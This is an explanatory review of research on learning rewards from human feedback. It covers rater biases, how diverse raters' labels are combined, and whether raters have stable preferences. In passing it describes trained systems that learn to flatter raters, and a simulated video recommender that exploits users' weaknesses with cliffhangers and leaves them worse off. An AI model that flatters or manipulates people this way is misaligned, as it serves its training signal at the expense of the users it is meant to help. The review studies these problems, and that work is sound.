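Hong and colleagues' bound also covers a wrong discount rate, but it assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. The crouching example doesn't meet that assumption, because a learner watching the robot could fit infinitely many reward functions by choosing different rewards for crouching and standing up. Ruling out such reward functions in advance can restore the guarantee, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, provided that the true one isn't ruled out. Chan and colleagues' random environments had only 64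 possible reward functions, which may be why an approximate model often sufficed there.

Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. Suppose flattery makes an answer seem 2 points better than it is, but the developer thinks the effect is 1.8 points. If the rater picks the flattering answer 73% of the time, the developer infers that it is 0.8 points worse than the other answer, when it is really 1 point worse. If the rater picks it 87% of the time, the developer infers that it is 0.1 points better, when it is really 0.1 points worse. Hong and colleagues' measure gives the same small error in both cases. Skalse and Abate's measure depends on how rewards rank behaviours, so with only these two options it gives no error in the first case and the largest possible error in the second.

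The better measure depends on how the developer will use the reward. A mistake of 0.2 points matters little if other differences between answers are much larger, but a system trained hard on this one difference will learn to flatter.

Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their flying. Its estimates improved steadily as the team shifted the learner's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of how they flew. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the team already had data on how the players flew.

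### Learning the mistakes from examples

A developer who doesn't know people's biases could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a system that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

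Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This helps, but it still allows for someone who always does the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore add one of two assumptions from outside the behaviour: either the person chooses almost perfectly, or the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

They then trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, and used it to infer the rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when they gave the network some known rewards.

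Supervised Reward Inference, Schwarzer and colleagues' method for predicting rewards directly from behaviour, avoids this problem. On Shah and colleagues' test, it matched or beat their network for all six kinds of simulated person, with and without random errors, and came close to the best possible score. It also worked well when a robot arm consistently reached for the wrong place, because the learner could work out the right place from the wrong one.

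The method is consistent with the no-free-lunch result because the examples with known rewards supply the missing assumption. It also can't separate people who behave identically. Suppose that, in the examples, 70% of the raters who always pick flattering answers want accuracy. The accurate answer is 1 point better for them and 1 point worse for the other 30%. With enough data, the method will learn that the accurate answer is 0.4 points better for everyone who behaves this way, which is a sensible average but wrong about what 30% of them want. A developer would probably have to ask real raters for the known rewards, which again means deciding which of their statements to trust.

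A system that learns people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day and is designed to get the user to finish it. Users benefit from videos that match their preferences, but tricks such as cliffhangers also keep them watching. A system given both a user's preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of videos, and left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose the video each user would most prefer got them to finish about 46%, but left them better off. Among the systems designed to maximise viewing, the one initially given only users' preferences did the least harm.

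Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. Their simulation supports this only for systems with the wrong goal. A system that aimed to benefit the user could use its knowledge of the user's biases to discount views that resulted from cliffhangers, just as a developer who knows how much flattery sways raters can correct the raters' labels.

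## Combining raters who differ: whose intentions the labels show

Even a developer who interprets every choice correctly still needs to know whose intentions it reflects. A rater who picks the answer with a draft letter may be expressing their own taste, guessing what the tenant wants or following the developer's guidelines. Training then combines this choice with those of many other people, some of whom want different things.

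### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the *evidence* role, raters know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the *authority* role, raters settle the question because of who they are, like a small legislature chosen at random from the public. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers would have decided differently.

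Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot may quote an offensive word from a song, and six say yes. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said, and at least four raters got it wrong. If the raters are evidence of what the community thinks, the 60–40 split is the finding. If they have the authority to decide the question, six votes may be enough.

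In terms of Bayes' rule, the rater's role determines whose reward function the label is evidence about. It also affects most practical decisions in collecting labels.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy? | Against the designers' answers, or by agreement between raters | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
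| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement or against the designers' answers | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

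Taking the majority verdict makes sense for questions of fact because independent errors tend to cancel out. If five raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Majority voting doesn't have this benefit for matters of taste, because they have no correct answer.

InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 assistant as an example of evidence. Its raters mostly interpreted the criteria for themselves, and Anthropic didn't filter them by agreement. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, hoping that a diverse crowd would make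 up for less checking.

The same choice can therefore mean different things in the two datasets. InstructGPT raters were supposed to follow the researchers' guidelines even against their own opinion, but Anthropic had asked for raters' own opinions, which a rater who guessed what the company wanted did not give.

### Can one label serve two roles?

Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are incoherent. Raters can't both have authority and extend the designers' judgment, because selecting them for agreement removes the independence that their authority depends on. Using raters both to extend the designers' judgment and to provide evidence usually means aiming at two standards and meeting neither, unless the designers want raters to follow some outside standard, such as the community's view of what is harmful. Raters can both provide evidence and have authority, as in a jury, whose verdict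 carries weight both because its members were chosen at random and because juries tend to get the facts right.

The objection to mixing authority with extension is convincing when a company advertises public input but removes raters who disagree with it. The company then seems to have handed over some responsibility for the system's behaviour while keeping control of it. But a legislature can have real authority within limits set by someone else, and Coyne accepts that raters' discretion can be limited. Designers could test whether raters understand the instructions and still accept the raters' verdicts on open questions.

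Some of Coyne's examples of incoherence are also debatable. He criticises InstructGPT's developers for testing whether applicants could identify speech that different groups find sensitive, because this treats raters as evidence. His own exception seems to cover this case, if the developers wanted their system to respect those groups' sensitivities. The harm from mixing roles also depends on how often the standards conflict. If the designers and the public would agree on 95% of answers, a rater's confusion about whom to represent matters only for the other 5%.

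Vague instructions seem a more serious problem. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told by whose standard. Some may have applied company policy and others their own values. Coyne suggests this partly explains why raters often disagree, which is plausible but untested.

Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each kind of question. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, knowledgeable raters could check medical doses, and a representative sample could decide how to handle political controversies. Someone still has to decide how much each set of labels counts when the sets conflict, and he acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again.

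### Sixty votes against forty

Ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to all the raters' labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this could go wrong with a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback would make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would slightly help the majority but badly hurt the students who need the money.

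Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B mentions it. For 60% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model with β = 1 fits this by scoring A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, as though every rater had the same slight preference for A. A chatbot trained to maximise this score gives everyone A.

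The average values favour B:

average value of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average value of B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The votes don't reveal this, because the 40% would have picked B just as consistently if it had been worth 1 to them instead of 10. In that case B's average would have been 0.4, and A would have been better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't determine which option has the higher average value.

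The averages are open to dispute because adding one person's 10 to another person's 1 assumes that both numbers are on the same scale. Choices can't confirm this, since they don determine the scale of a person's rewards separately from β. Many economists therefore doubt that such comparisons between people have any factual basis. Asking for ratings doesn't solve the problem, since two people who value an outcome equally may rate it 10 and 3.

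One response is to rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1. In the example, B is then worth 1 to the minority, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But this rescaling also compares people, because it assumes that a high-income student gains as much from skipping an irrelevant paragraph as a low-income student gains from learning how to pay for college. Most people would reject that assumption here, but they would be relying on knowledge of the students' lives that the labels don't contain.

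### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the college example, it is the student's family income. It can also be a rater's mood or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each option any score, and comparisons that include every pair equally often.

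The difference from a simple majority appears with a third answer, C, which discusses the grant for ten paragraphs. The 60% prefer A to B and B to C. The 40% want to hear about the grant but not at such length, so they prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

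The reward model now scores B highest, although 60% of users prefer A to either alternative. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B gains because everyone prefers it to C, so an answer's score depends partly on which other answers the chatbot happened to write. In this example, the low-income students benefit only because C was included.

Pooling does rank answers by average value in some cases. Roughly, it is enough for people's differences from the average to be independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This might hold for random lapses of attention, but it fails in the college example, where users differ much more over B than over A.

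### What raters' mistakes reveal

The votes in the example contain no information about strength of preference because no rater makes mistakes. If raters are instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, since A is worth 1 point more to them than B, while the minority picks B almost every time. B then wins 56% of comparisons. If B had been worth only 1 point more than A to the minority, A would have won 55%.

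But the signal is limited. Even if B were worth 100 to the minority, it would still win only 56% of comparisons, because the minority can't choose it more than 100% of the time. With β = 10, hardly anyone makes a mistake, and A wins 60% again.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value this can cost. They put everyone's values on a common scale from 0 to 1, which takes for granted that values are comparable between people. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

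(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5, so the worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable. The proof uses an example with a small minority who value one answer at 1 and a majority who slightly prefer all the others. If the groups are the right size, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so the comparisons don't distinguish the valuable answer from the rest.

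Ordinary RLHF has a higher distortion than this minimum. With β at 5 and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion can't exceed about 6.4. Developers normally do limit drift, and the worst case then grows exponentially with β. This happens because the reward model fits frequent comparisons at the expense of rare ones. If the chatbot has to choose between two answers that raters seldom compared, their scores may be in the wrong order.

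Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half its comparisons against any other mix the chatbot could produce. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the minimum. These results describe worst cases built from unusual populations, so they don't show how much RLHF loses in practice.

### Learning a range of rewards

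A developer who can't recover the average value might still want to know where people disagree. For this purpose, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, each distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss when a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

loss = −log Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

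where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. If raters split over an answer in ways that no single score can explain, the model can fit their choices by giving that answer a wider curve. A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels.

The team tested both on Anthropic's comparisons. Raters had been asked to choose the more helpful answer in half of these and the more harmless one in the other half. The models weren't told which criterion applied, so it was hidden context. The team then had the models score a safe answer and a harmful one to each of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The cautious versions in the table score each answer at the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of at its average.

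| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Correctly picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution, which penalises answers that score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, but it did reveal the hidden context. In the models' estimates, missing information accounted for more of the variation in reward when the team combined the two datasets than when it used either alone.

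Caution suits jailbreaks because the disputed answer is dangerous, but it would be a poor rule for the college chatbot. Even a learner that knew the true averages and spreads would give B a standard deviation of 4.9 and A one of 0.49. If both distributions are normal, the 1st percentile is about −7.4 for B and −0.5 for A, so the cautious rule picks A and leaves out the grant. The rule counts a large benefit to some people as a risk, because a wide distribution doesn't show who disagrees or why.

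### Finding out what the user meant

Some disagreements disappear when raters know more about the user. A physics student who asks why the sky is blue needs an explanation of how light scatters, while a five-year-old may do better with a comparison to a flashlight. Two raters who imagine different users will choose different answers, even if they would agree on the best answer for each user.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore divide the task into identifying the context and judging the answers in that context. They show that the error in the estimated reward gap between two answers is at most the sum of two parts:

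error ≤ |true gap − estimated gap, both in the true context| + |estimated gap in the true context − estimated gap in the assumed context|

Suppose the user is a child, for whom the flashlight answer is really 3 points better. With that information, the model would estimate that it is 2 points better, so the first part of the error is 1. But the model treats the user as a student and estimates that the flashlight answer is 2 points worse. The second part is 4, the difference between 2 and −2. Most of the error here comes from misjudging what the user wanted, so asking one question about the user would help more than collecting more comparisons.

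This approach requires models that use context. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends on a stated criterion. An existing reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without the criterion and 87% with it. After training on such examples, a model of the same size reached 98.5%. The team deliberately made the examples easy to judge once the reader knows the context, so real requests are probably harder. They also found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile of that user.

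Knowing the context doesn't resolve every conflict. The developer of the college chatbot could learn each student's income and predict their choices perfectly, but would still have to weigh the two groups against each other if everyone had to get the same answer.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can apply these methods only if the data still shows who disagreed. Many datasets contain one label per comparison or combine several into a single verdict. If three of five raters prefer an answer and the developer records only the majority, a 60% preference looks the same as a unanimous one. A reward model trained on the individual labels would learn to score the preferred answer about 0.4 points higher than the other, while training on the majority verdict would push the model to keep widening that gap.

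Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve disagreement among raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the diversity of human values. They cite an analysis of two public datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. In one typical case, one rater preferred a plain list of blue cocktail recipes, and another preferred a set with a friendly introduction.

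Raters often disagree for ordinary reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples by hand and found that raters disagreed about length, format and personal taste, as well as about when a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. The study also found that individuals frequently differ in how much detail they want, although developers often describe raters as biased toward long answers.

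Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and publishing each rater's labels. Publishing the labels is useful even to people who don't share their view of diversity. A developer who wants raters to extend company policy may treat disagreement as noise, but other researchers could use the same labels to study what the public wants. However, the labels alone don't show why two raters disagree. The raters may have different values, one may know more, or their answers may change from day to day.

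### A reward model for each rater

If users can receive different answers, the developer may not need a compromise. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while choosing at random in proportion to the votes disappoints every user about half the time. A system that knows which answer each user prefers can give it to them.

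Their model learns a set of features that all raters share and a weight on each feature for each rater h:

reward for h = Σ (amount of feature in the answer) × (h's weight on that feature)

Suppose the features in the college example are brevity and financial advice. A has 1 unit of brevity, and B has 1 unit of financial advice. A high-income student with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on financial advice gets A, and a low-income student with weights of 0 and 10 gets B. The average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 4 if everyone got B. The developer also no longer has to compare one student's 10 with another's 1, because each student's answer depends only on that student's preferences.

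For a new user, the model keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few examples. Barreto and colleagues tested this without individual people. They first used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. In a more realistic test, which used existing reward models in place of users, the method in most cases matched or beat models that ignore differences between raters.

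The paper also has advice on how to spend a labelling budget. When a developer uses labels to estimate how well a model predicts the population's choices, the variance of the estimate is

(variance within raters / labels per rater + variance between raters) / number of raters

If both variances are 1, a thousand labels from ten raters give (0.01 + 1) / 10, or about 0.1. A thousand labels from a thousand raters give 2 / 1,000, or 0.002. More labels from the same ten people would hardly help, since the developer would only learn more about those ten. But one label reveals little about a person's weights, so a developer who wants to serve particular users still needs several from each.

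Personal reward models don't help when an answer affects other people. Users can't each settle privately whether a chatbot should write a defamatory leaflet, for example. These models can also learn each user's mistakes along with their values, so someone easily swayed by flattery may get more of it.

### Raters who exaggerate

When a developer does pool the labels, raters who know this can misreport their preferences to change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this. In the example with three answers, B wins with an average of 70% against A's 60%. The majority could get A instead by claiming to prefer the ten-paragraph answer C to B. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons with C, so its average would drop to 40% while A's stayed at 60%. The reward model would also wrongly learn that most users would rather read ten paragraphs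 about the grant than a brief mention.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each try to steer the trained system toward their own preferences. In one example, two raters each value only one quality, which we can imagine as detail for the first and warmth for the second. A balanced answer has 0.5 units of each, and a technical answer has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

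If both raters are honest, the balanced answer has a total value of 1 and the technical one 0.75, so the system learns to give the balanced answer. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it. The reported values of warmth then cancel out, and the technical answer appears better, by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25, and the second loses 0.5. With one existing method for combining raters, a single rater who exaggerates this way can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

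A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best average value. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. The other raters may want the opposite of what that rater wants, or both options may be worthless to everyone.

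The team's own method gives up some protection to avoid this loss. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight on each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. The median limits exaggeration because an extreme report can't move it very far. If five raters' weights on warmth are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1 and the average is 1.4. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 3, the average rises to 20.8, but the median is still 1.

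Under certain conditions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater provides more labels. If the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best average. The conditions include that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. The proof also relies on the median of many raters' weights being close to their average.

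That last condition fails in the college example. Of every ten students, six prefer A by 1 point and four prefer B by 10, so the median student prefers A by 1 point and the chatbot leaves out the grant. Using the median prevents the four students from overriding the majority by pretending to care ten times as much, but it also means the chatbot leaves out the grant when they really do care that much.

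## Whether raters have a stable preference to report

Taking the median of several raters' weights makes sense only if each rater has a preference before being asked. The rater models in earlier sections assume this too. They allow for raters who make mistakes, lack information or try to teach, but always treat them as reporting an existing preference more or less accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual version of this assumption, in which there is a fixed probability that people would prefer the first of any two answers, and each label is a noisy sample from it. Decades of research on surveys and gambling give reasons to doubt this assumption.

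### People who answer without an opinion

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people changed their answers so often that they seemed to be choosing almost at random. Converse later called such answers *non-attitudes*, because the people who gave them had no real opinion on the question.

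Converse found that answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is what guessing would produce. If people had instead changed their minds, the changes should have built up over time. For example, if 10% of people change sides every two years, 18% will be on a different side after four. Some of the data could fit an extreme model in which some people never change their opinion and everyone else guesses.

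Under that model, asking a question twice identifies only half the guessers. If 40% of people guess between two options, 20% of all people will switch answers and another 20% will repeat their first answer by chance. The other 60% have a real opinion, so 80% look consistent, and a quarter of those have no real opinion.

Some later political scientists think the public has more real opinions than Converse believed. Raters also have an easier task than his respondents when one of the two answers is clearly better. They are more like his respondents when a developer asks them whether an answer is politically neutral, or how harmful an unfamiliar request is.

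### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A person can also give firm answers that contradict each other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

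The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Random mistakes would have produced similar numbers of reversals in both directions, since the choices were split almost evenly. Nor were the students indifferent between the bets, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

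Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds matter more.

The effect also appeared in a version with real money and 14 carefully instructed students, who answered every question three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for 400, gaining 150 points each time. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after seeing how such a loop would lose them points. The other two insisted that both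 answers reflected how they felt.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews later research on preference reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and tested 13 objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters of chatbot answers seldom face these conditions.

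Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, so it depends on how they are asked. The Boltzmann-rational model instead assumes that raters already have a preference and report it with occasional errors. Research on preference reversals fits Slovic's account better.

If raters are like the third umpire, ratings and comparisons may put the same answers in different orders, and neither order would be the true one. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots side by side, then rate and rank them. People gave their highest rating and their top rank to the same chatbot in only 68.8% of trials. The study doesn't show whether these mismatches tend to go in one direction, as the reversals with bets do.

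People's general wishes seem more stable. The same participants had each written a short statement in 2023 about how AI should behave, and two years later 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. Even if these wishes are stable, a person may not have a score in mind for a particular answer before being asked to rate it.

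### Four types of response

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to training data. It argues that developers should find out whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them, and it distinguishes four types of response. The scores in the table come from the PRISM dataset, and each set contains one person's repeated scores for the same answer.

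| Type | What the rater does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
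| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expresses real values or tastes, perhaps unsettled ones | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

In their notation, a rater's preference between two answers can be 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means that no preference exists. The label depends on this preference and on the conditions of the question, such as its wording and timing. A single label can't reveal a ∅, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again under different conditions:

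- A *temporal* test repeats the question later. Failing it suggests a non-attitude.
- A *framing* test changes the wording but not the meaning. Failing it suggests a constructed preference.
- An *order* test swaps the positions of the two answers. Failing it suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
- A *cross-item* test checks whether the rater takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value.

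For the first three, a rater's score is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer, or an answer within about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who guesses between two options scores about 50%. The raters who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scored 68%.

None of the four tests switches between choosing and rating, so the student who always chose the safer bet but always priced it lower would pass the temporal test.

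### Forty-four identical answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk to chatbots and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. Ghafouri and colleagues searched this data for cases where one person scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They found 136. In 44 of these, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were exactly the same, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points.

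The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. It had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how often people contradict themselves. That would require the number of identical answers that people scored consistently, which the paper doesn't give. Each case is a pair of scores, so the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 may account for three of them.

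The classification depends heavily on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange. They saw no basis for one in greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such exchanges as non-attitudes. They used the content of the exchanges to choose the categories, then took the close match between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

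PRISM was not designed to test people twice, either. After the first turn of a conversation, participants scored two answers from the same chatbot, and short replies to a greeting or a thank-you could easily be identical. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that even two different versions of Claude gave the same person identical text in 25 opening turns. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be scores for two copies shown on one screen, rather than scores one person gave on two occasions. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, so some raters may have left the slider near the middle instead of scoring a duplicate.

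The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. This is hard to reconcile with its main count, in which 136 of 683 pairs (20%) conflict. An appendix gives a larger count of 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, with 55% in conflict. That count may include different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM participants scored up to four answers at a time. If so, a rater who scored a good answer above a bad one would count as inconsistent.

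### Harm ratings that change with the wording

In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

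| Equivalent pair | Gaps of more than 30 points | Average score for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Manipulating a reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The reactor pair gives the best evidence that wording matters, because the group's average moved by 15 points. With the app pair, individual scores changed just as often but the average hardly moved, which looks more like random variation. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a careful rater could disagree. For example, one app prompt includes "without exploiting them", and the other requests detailed steps. Without identical prompts for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% is due to wording and how much to raters' ordinary inconsistency.

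In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other, but 7.9% of paired ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

The most striking figure in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated or reworded prompts. The team sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated

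inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores

Suppose a rater gives five privacy prompts scores of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, and their scores on other topics vary just as much. Their ratio is 1, which counts as no better than random, even though they may have been distinguishing an innocent question about privacy law from a request to stalk someone. A rater who scores every privacy prompt between 90 and 100, and harmless topics much lower, gets a ratio near zero even if they noticed only each prompt's topic.

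The measure may therefore favour strict raters. The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency, but the same pattern could arise because raters who condemn a whole topic get lower ratios. They also describe 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering, but it is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

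The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they included only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11%. The published 18.6% seems to be the two counts added together. Verdicts also flipped when the more consistent raters were removed, which suggests that part of the effect comes from discarding half the raters, whichever half it is.

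### Weak preference or artefact?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better noise models can handle all of this. A rater who picks answer A 75% of the time fits the Bradley-Terry model well, with a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation. Whether it is right depends on why the rater's answer changes.

If a rater picks answer A over answer B three times in four, whatever the order of the answers and the wording of the question, the 75/25 split reflects a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But a rater who has no preference and always picks the first answer will produce the same split if the developer happens to show A first three-quarters of the time. That split comes from the order of the answers, and it would be 50/50 if each answer came first equally often.

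A third rater might prefer the short answer for tenants in a hurry and the one with a draft letter for tenants who need help writing. They might imagine the hurried tenant three-quarters of the time. This rater has two strong preferences that depend on what the tenant needs, which is relevant, so the developer should record which tenant they had in mind. Small samples also make choices harder to interpret, since someone guessing at random has a 31% chance of picking A at least three times in four trials.

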